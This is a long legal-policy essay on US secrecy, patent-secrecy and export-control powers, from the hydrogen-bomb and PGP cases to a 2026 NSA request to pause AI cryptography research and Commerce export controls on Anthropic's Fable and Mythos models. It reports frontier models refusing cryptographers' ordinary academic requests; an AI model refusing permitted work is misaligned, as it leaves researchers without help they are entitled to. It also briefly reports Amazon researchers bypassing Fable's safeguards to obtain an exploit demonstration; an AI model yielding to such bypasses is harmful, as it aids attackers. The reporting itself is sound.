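The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to generate energy. Data stays in the category until the government removes it.

The definition of restricted data applies no matter who produces the information. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home from library books has created restricted data before any official knows of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Unlike ordinary classified information, which becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, restricted data is secret until an official decides to release it.

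Anyone who communicates restricted data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign country faces up to ten years in prison. If they intend that result, the maximum is life. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop them beforehand.

Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program, applied the rule to KMS Industries, a Michigan company that wanted to produce fusion power with lasers. The commission regarded some of the company's ideas as restricted data. KMS continued the research at its own expense, but only under an agreement with the commission. Such cases were rare, because the government owned the main nuclear plants and paid most of the people who knew enough to discover anything sensitive.

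### *United States v. Progressive*

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had pieced the principles together from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate on nuclear arms while protecting very little. The Department of Energy obtained a copy and offered to rewrite the article without the parts it considered restricted data. The editors refused, and the government sued.

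Judge Robert Warren stopped publication on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. His orders were prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance and which American courts rarely allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought Morland's article was different because the Pentagon Papers were about past events, and because the Atomic Energy Act authorized an injunction against the article, while no statute had authorized one against the Papers.

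Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage the magazine's freedom to publish, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The case collapsed because the information was already public. A researcher for the defense found reports with similar details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory, after officials had declassified them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much the same ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive*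 ran the article in its November issue.

The appeals court had heard the case but never ruled on it. No higher court has decided whether the Constitution lets the government suppress nuclear information that a private person works out from public sources, so Warren's injunction is weak authority for a similar order today. The injunction was also of limited practical use because it bound the magazine, but everyone else could infer from the lawsuit that the article was roughly right, which gave amateurs a reason to reconstruct it.

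### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to any technology, but only if someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and other designated agencies. If an agency head concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must order the applicant to keep it secret, even if the government funded none of the work.

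The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts, and may not publish or disclose the invention or file for a patent abroad without permission. Someone who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. An order runs for a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce.

Once the Patent Office finds that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, the owner can ask the agency for compensation for the damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree on a sum, the owner can sue. Proving the damage is hard because the order prevented the sales that would have shown what the invention was worth.

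Just over 6,000 patent secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Most were renewals of earlier orders.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages private and proving who sent them. The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, and until the 1970s it had little competition from researchers outside government. Then academics at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published methods that let two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Good public cryptography would protect American banks, but also the foreign governments whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

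In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main society in the field, warning that members who published or presented work on cryptography might be breaking arms export rules. He signed as an ordinary member, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this.

The letter had no legal force and the government prosecuted nobody, but researchers and their universities took precautions. The MIT researchers held back copies of their paper while lawyers considered the risk. At a conference that October, Stanford's Martin Hellman presented his graduate students' results himself, because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend.

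In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had tried to patent. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, conceded that the order had been a mistake. The inventors of a voice scrambler, who received a secrecy order the same month but had no university to support them, had to wait until the autumn for theirs to be lifted.

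Inman wanted a law that would let the NSA review cryptography papers before publication. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, instead convened a group of academics and an NSA representative. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes or ask them not to publish. Authors could refuse, and an advisory committee would hear disputes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would weaken research that civilians needed to protect their data.

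It is hard to establish how many papers went through the review, but the NSA seems to have objected to few of them. Congress never made the review compulsory, and it fell out of use as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad.

While it lasted, the review worked better on companies than on individuals. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, on new encryption methods. The agency advised Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox complied. But a copy had already reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

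### The request of 2026

In July 2026 AI companies were still publishing this kind of research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The findings affected no system in use.

By then the companies were also telling the government about unpublished results. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.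 Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

The New York Times reported the request on December 3. Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, also named Google. The sources said Google's work had stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had paused in October.

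VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). OpenAI's Sam Altman came close to confirming government involvement when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

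Any pause on research did not stop all publication. On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to those standards immediately. In an announcement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency attributed part of the urgency to separate discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. It also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The government kept the discoveries secret, and the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said his company had been briefed but could not share the details.

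### The companies' reply

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

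They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

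The statement defends testing models for cryptographic ability on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time. It also endorses cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It does not mention a pause. The companies therefore accepted secrecy about their results but argued against halting the work.

The White House circulated the statement along with one by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending*, Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" and reminded the companies of their commitments in a White House accord, but he did not claim any power to compel them.

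### Goldwasser's objection

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosure because the operators of a vulnerable system need time to replace it. She opposes slowing discovery because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though that interest does not obviously favor either side of this dispute.

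The comparison with nuclear weapons supports her. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so secrecy is one barrier among several. Breaking a cipher may take only computers once the method is known. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, a long pause could let foreign laboratories take the lead in this field.

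The NSA's strongest argument is that a short delay may be enough. The companies need until 2027 to replace their own encryption, and many organizations will take longer. Until they finish, a spy could steal any new method of attack. This is a good reason to limit who sees the results but a weaker reason to stop looking for attacks, because defenders can't replace a broken system before they know it is broken.

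Beyond a pause, the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and a rule that it see significant findings first. Seeing findings first would help it warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but it could also use the findings to read foreign messages, and each warning would shorten the time it had to do so. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to undermine cryptography, including its influence on a federal standard for generating keys. That history is a reason to give another body a say in what happens to findings.

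### Which powers could turn the request into an order

None of the existing powers fits the NSA's proposals well. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the agency's legal authority unclear, and Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

| Power | When it applies | Effect on a company's own cryptography research |
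|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or material | None |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | None, unless the company applies |
| Classification | The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government | Covers work under a classified contract and results that use classified information |
| Export controls | Technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | Could limit sharing and exclude foreign staff |
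| Defense Production Act | The government needs goods or services for defense | Little, because the Act is meant to compel production |
| Court injunction without a specific statute | The government proves grave and immediate harm | Might delay publication, but would hardly stop research |

Export controls are the strongest of these if a company resists. The Commerce Department used them against two Anthropic models in June, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. But a license requirement for sharing technology with foreigners would not by itself prohibit American employees from studying a cipher in California.

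Classification would be more effective if the companies agreed to it. The small team that the NSA reportedly wants could work under a government contract, with clearances and signed promises of secrecy. Its results would then be classified, and a member who published them could go to prison. Courts enforce such promises strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former intelligence officer give up his profits from a book he had published without the agreed review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. One of the Reuters sources warned that foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

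Congress could also create a category for cryptography similar to restricted data. Such a law would give the government a specific statute to rely on, which it had against *The Progressive* but lacked against the newspapers in 1971. But the law would cover a subject that thousands of people teach and study, and judges would probably demand more proof of danger than Warren did for the hydrogen bomb. A ban on running certain experiments might survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on publishing the results, because the First Amendment clearly protects publication and courts have said much less about research.

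For now the NSA may not need an order. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June executive order, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models under scrutiny that it does not publicize. A company that wants its next model released has reason to agree to a request about cryptography. The Constitution limits such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. But a plaintiff would need evidence of a threat, which is hard to get when the talks are secret and the companies publicly praise their cooperation.

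The cryptographer Paul Grubbs, in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), reports that frontier models have begun to refuse colleagues' ordinary academic requests, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced further restrictions on the use of its models for cryptography. Grubbs considers the safety concerns legitimate but fears that the NSA could gain the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. In 1981 professors could ignore the agency's advice and publish anyway, but those whose research depends on a company's model cannot ignore its refusals, and they have no First Amendment claim against a private company that acts on its own. They can only switch to another model, perhaps a Chinese one with published weights.

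## How export rules work, and what they did to cryptography and satellites

American export rules apply to privately owned, unclassified technology. They limit which foreign buyers may have it and, in some cases, which foreigners inside the United States may see it. The State Department licenses weapons and related know-how on its Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items and most other goods, software and technology. An exporter first has to find out which department is in charge, because their rules differ greatly.

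| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a close ally | Usually needs a license | Often needs none |
| Item missing from the department's list | Outside its rules | May still need a license because of the buyer or the use |
| Foreign product with American parts | Controlled if it contains any listed part | Usually controlled if controlled American parts exceed 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for Iran and a few other countries |
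| Foreign engineer in the United States | Every citizenship the person has held counts | Only the latest citizenship or permanent residency counts |

### From the list to the license

A company in Ohio that wants to sell a machine tool abroad starts with the Commerce Department's control list. If the tool is precise enough to make parts for weapons, the list includes a number for it and the reasons it is controlled. The company then looks up the destination on a chart. The same tool can go to Germany without a license but needs one for Malaysia.

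Next, the company checks the buyer against government lists of restricted parties. It also has to consider how the product will be used. Even a lathe that isn't on the control list needs a license if the seller knows it will help make a nuclear weapon. Finally, an exception may remove the need for a license, for instance when the company is replacing a broken part. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

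BIS can also bypass the list by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a named item. BIS does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic probably relied on the same power.

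### A foreign engineer in San Francisco

An engineer grew up in China, later became a Canadian citizen and works in San Francisco on a work visa. Her employer designs a laser sensor, and exporting the design data requires a Commerce Department license for China but not for Canada. If a colleague explains the design to her or lets her read the drawings on a screen, the company has released controlled technology to a foreign person. The law treats this release as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export, even though nothing has left California.

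Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the release counts as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. That is Canada, so the company needs no license. If she were still a Chinese citizen, the company would need a license before the conversation.

The result changes if the sensor is on the Munitions List. The State Department then treats the release as an export to every country where she has ever been a citizen, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. Those countries include China, to which the United States refuses to export arms. Her employer would have to keep the drawings from her until she became an American permanent resident. The deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents or people with refugee status, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

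Commerce's rule covers technology and source code, the text that programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. The engineer can therefore use a finished program even if her employer has to hide its source code from her.

### The exemption for published information

Commerce's rules do not apply to unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Placing it in a library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website is enough. The exemption also covers manuscripts sent to a journal for publication, the contents of university courses and basic research results that the researchers are free to publish. Researchers who voluntarily submit work for government review, as some cryptographers did in the 1980s, keep the exemption if they release it in line with the review.

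The exemption depends on openness, so a company that keeps its results secret brings them under the rules. A company can also take its unclassified designs out of Commerce's control by publishing them. Exempting published material makes sense for a textbook, because a foreign government can buy one anyway. But it also means that the rules restrict firms that guard their technology far more than firms that give it away.

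Export rules generally exempt published material, but BIS makes two exceptions. It controls computer files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even after someone posts them online. It also controls published encryption software unless the software meets extra conditions, which remain from a long fight over whether the government could keep strong codes out of foreign hands.

### Strong encryption as a munition

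For most of the Cold War, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption, and the State Department classed it as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government also used export controls to influence the domestic market, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions of their products.

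In 1992 American software companies made a deal with the NSA that let them export programs with weak encryption. These programs typically used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student used idle time on about 120 workstations to find such a key in eight days.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a much stronger program for protecting email and files, called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He gave it to friends in 1991, and in June somebody posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. People around the world were soon using it. *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (Markoff, 1993) reported that a federal grand jury had demanded records from two companies that sold versions of PGP. Both said they had no plans to sell it abroad.

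Zimmermann faced possible criminal charges for more than two years. He said he had not put the program on the internet himself. On January 11, 1996, prosecutors dropped the investigation without giving a reason, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). One prosecutor, quoted in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, warned that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first".

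In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could take abroad. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The rules still exempt printed books of encryption source code, but they don't automatically exempt the same text in electronic form.

### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to offer companies strong encryption that it could decode. In April 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip for telephones, with encryption designed by the NSA (The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993)). Each chip had its own key, which would be split between two separate agencies. Police with a wiretap order could collect both parts and decode the call. The White House said it expected to grant export licenses, case by case, to American companies that wanted to use the chip to protect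 their own communications abroad.

AT&T had already announced a telephone device with ordinary encryption. The government persuaded it to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a significant number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that no other company ever made a full product with the system.

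In 1994 he found a way around it. At the start of each call, the chip sent a data field containing the key for that call in a form the government could unlock. The receiving chip would not work unless a checksum, a short number calculated from the field and the key, was correct. The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until the other chip accepted one, and then talk over a strongly encrypted line while police received a useless key. Critics also asked why criminals would choose a code the government had announced it could break. The digital rights group EFF says the proposal was dead by 1996.

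### The move to Commerce and the relaxation of 2000

President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996. The new rules kept most of the restrictions and excluded encryption software from several exceptions open to other software, including the one for publicly available programs. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop versions that let the authorities recover the keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days.

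Companies complained that foreign competitors were taking their customers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that the foreign supply was spreading to more countries. It counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The Department of Commerce had argued that controls could still work because most of the new suppliers were in friendly countries and a small group of companies dominated the market. But the controls would work only if those countries enforced similar limits, and people who already have copies of a free program don't need a supplier.

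Congressional committees approved bills to loosen the controls, but none became law. In January 2000, the administration loosened them. Companies could sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government, and since 2021 most have not had to notify it.

The old export limits were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the short keys once meant for foreign customers and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

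### What the courts decided about code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle to make a point about the export rules. The State Department controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can reverse. Snuffle turned such a function into a way to encrypt data. In 1992 Bernstein asked the department whether he could publish it. It said he needed a munitions license for the program and even for the paper describing it, though it later gave up its claim to the paper.

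Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the State Department's licensing was an unlawful prior restraint. She reached the same conclusion about Commerce's rules in 1997. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. Under the rules, officials could refuse any license they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once an application went to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

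The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain it want to encrypt messages, not discuss the code. He was right about most users, but the government said it would control the code regardless of the ideas it expressed, so the rules would also stop the few who did want to discuss it.

The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion is not a precedent, though it is often cited as having established that code is speech. In September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed the rules, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel without ruling on it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer said it would not use the remaining rules to prosecute legitimate researchers. Patel dismissed the case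 in 2003, telling Bernstein he could return if the government seriously threatened to enforce those rules (McCullagh, 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*).

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Commerce had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but might need a license for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The judges added that national security can outweigh free speech and returned the case to the lower court to consider the relaxed rules.

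No appeals court ruling still in force settles whether the government may require a license to publish encryption source code. Neither appeals court decided whether object code is speech. Model weights are closer to object code than to source code, since people run them but cannot read them as an explanation of anything.

### Satellites on Chinese rockets

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course on its first flight and crashed about 22 seconds after liftoff, killing at least six people. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Foreign operators had been launching American-built satellites on Chinese rockets since 1990 because the rockets were cheap.

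Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover another launch. Loral led the review, and engineers from its competitor Hughes took part. The reviewers sent a draft to the Chinese before the State Department saw it. Hughes had also discussed an earlier crash, in January 1995, with Chinese engineers. A Commerce Department official had approved that exchange without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department.

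A ballistic missile uses much of the same technology as a space rocket, so both inquiries focused more on the companies' advice than on their satellites. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that the companies had helped China make its rockets more reliable. Scholars at Stanford criticized the committee's report for weak evidence and factual errors. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002 without admitting wrongdoing. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

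In 1996, Clinton moved export control of the last commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Congress blamed Commerce for being too lenient and put all commercial satellites back on the Munitions List from March 1999. Because Congress did this by statute, no president could remove them without Congress's consent. Satellite makers then needed State Department approval even for detailed technical talks with customers and insurers in allied countries.

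### The disputed cost

The American share of the market fell, but estimates of the loss differ widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, said the country's share of commercial satellite exports dropped from about three quarters in 1995 to a quarter in 2005. It put the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. In a survey that the Commerce Department and the Air Force published in 2007, companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls, less than a third of the trade group's annual average.

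Both numbers come from companies with an interest in looser rules. Satellite orders also fell after the telecommunications crash of 2001, and European manufacturers would probably have grown even without the controls. Since orders are few and large, a handful of contracts can change a country's share for the year. American companies almost certainly lost business because of the controls, but these figures don't show how much of the loss was due to them rather than to other causes.

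The clearest evidence of harm is a satellite that European engineers designed to avoid the rules. The State Department controls any foreign satellite that contains even one part from its list, so the company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite with no such parts. China bought several and launched them on its own rockets. In 2013, some of the satellite's American components turned out to need State Department licenses, and the company stopped offering it.

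After the Pentagon and the State Department reported in 2012 that most commercial satellites could safely leave the Munitions List, Congress gave the president back the power to move them off it. Most moved to the Commerce Department's control in 2014, but Congress kept the ban on sending them to China. BIS also treats a change of owner as an export, so selling an American satellite in orbit to a Chinese company counts as an export, even though launching it did not.

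### When export limits held

The satellite controls kept American hardware away from China. Loral built a satellite called ChinaSat 8 for a Chinese customer, could not get a license to deliver it and eventually sold it to someone else. Satellites are easier to control than advice because they weigh several tons, few factories can build them, and nobody can launch one unnoticed. Advice is as easy to copy as PGP was, and the reviewers' draft on the 1996 crash reached China by fax. Congress tightened the rules three years later, too late to recover that advice.

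Foreign supply weakened the controls on encryption faster than those on satellites. Programmers in dozens of countries could write encryption software from published mathematics without any American components. European satellite makers still depended on American electronics, so the State Department kept some influence over what they sold to China.

Industry pressure worked faster for encryption than for satellites. Every company that wanted to sell software or take payments online had a reason to push for looser encryption rules, and the president could relax them by regulation. There were few satellite makers, and they had to persuade Congress to change a law it had passed in response to suspected help with Chinese missiles.

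Only the encryption rules faced a serious challenge in court, because publishing a program looks much more like speech than shipping a satellite does. The government changed the rules shortly before Judge Patel's ruling in December 1996 and again before the Ninth Circuit's rehearing, so it never had to defend the same rules throughout the case. It announced the second change two weeks before the court agreed to the rehearing, which suggests that business complaints mattered at least as much as the fear of losing.

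An exporter with no free speech claim has fewer grounds for a legal challenge. Congress has exempted Commerce's export decisions from the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies. A company that loses its foreign customers because of an is-informed letter therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and it usually cannot win by arguing that the decision was unreasonable.

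## Export rules applied to AI models and chips

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that filter out requests resembling hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department required an export license for both. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

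### From the release to the withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

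At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to send either model abroad or to give any foreign national anywhere access to it, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's analysis *License to model* (2026). Within hours, it had disabled both models for every customer, though its older models stayed available.

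Americans lost access to the models too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, and cut off Americans abroad. For a business account, Anthropic would have had to know whether each employee who used it was a foreign national.

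In the following weeks Anthropic could perhaps have verified some American customers, but many of them employ foreigners. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers who work from Canada. Restoring Fable to American companies would not have helped those developers unless the government had also exempted them.

On June 26, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex to a second letter. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The change also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos therefore came back first,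 although it has fewer safeguards than Fable. The government knew who would use Mythos, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable.

In a third letter, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable was available to the public again the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users and several promises by Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

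The promise about future models went beyond the two products in dispute. Export rules do not require a developer to show officials a model before releasing it at home, so Commerce had obtained cooperation it could not have ordered under those rules. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was describing what could happen to a developer that ignores the voluntary early-access arrangement in the June 2 executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already criticized the letter as "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

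### What the government and Anthropic said about the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He argued that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler denied that the letter "was based on a phone call" and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

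Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the one demonstration of an exploit.

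If those tests are right, removing Fable denied a foreign attacker almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But officials had a broader concern, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking ability, and a small gap in them might lead to a bigger one. No tester had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, and Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

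Anthropic found a fix within the 18 days. It trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. This suggests that Anthropic could meet the request Sacks described, though perhaps not as quickly as officials wanted.

The accounts of the warning are partly compatible, since officials could have asked Anthropic to act without showing it written evidence. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the government first raised its concern and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

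### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Sending Fable's weights to Beijing would be an export on almost any reading of the rules. A customer in Beijing who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Lutnick's letter covered both situations, but answering the customer's question is much harder to treat as an export under existing law.

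BIS had long taken the opposite view of remote use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, it treated access to cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to such access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so. The vote is only modest evidence of what the law already meant, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt.

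The deemed-export rule does not easily cover access to a model like Fable, because it requires a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

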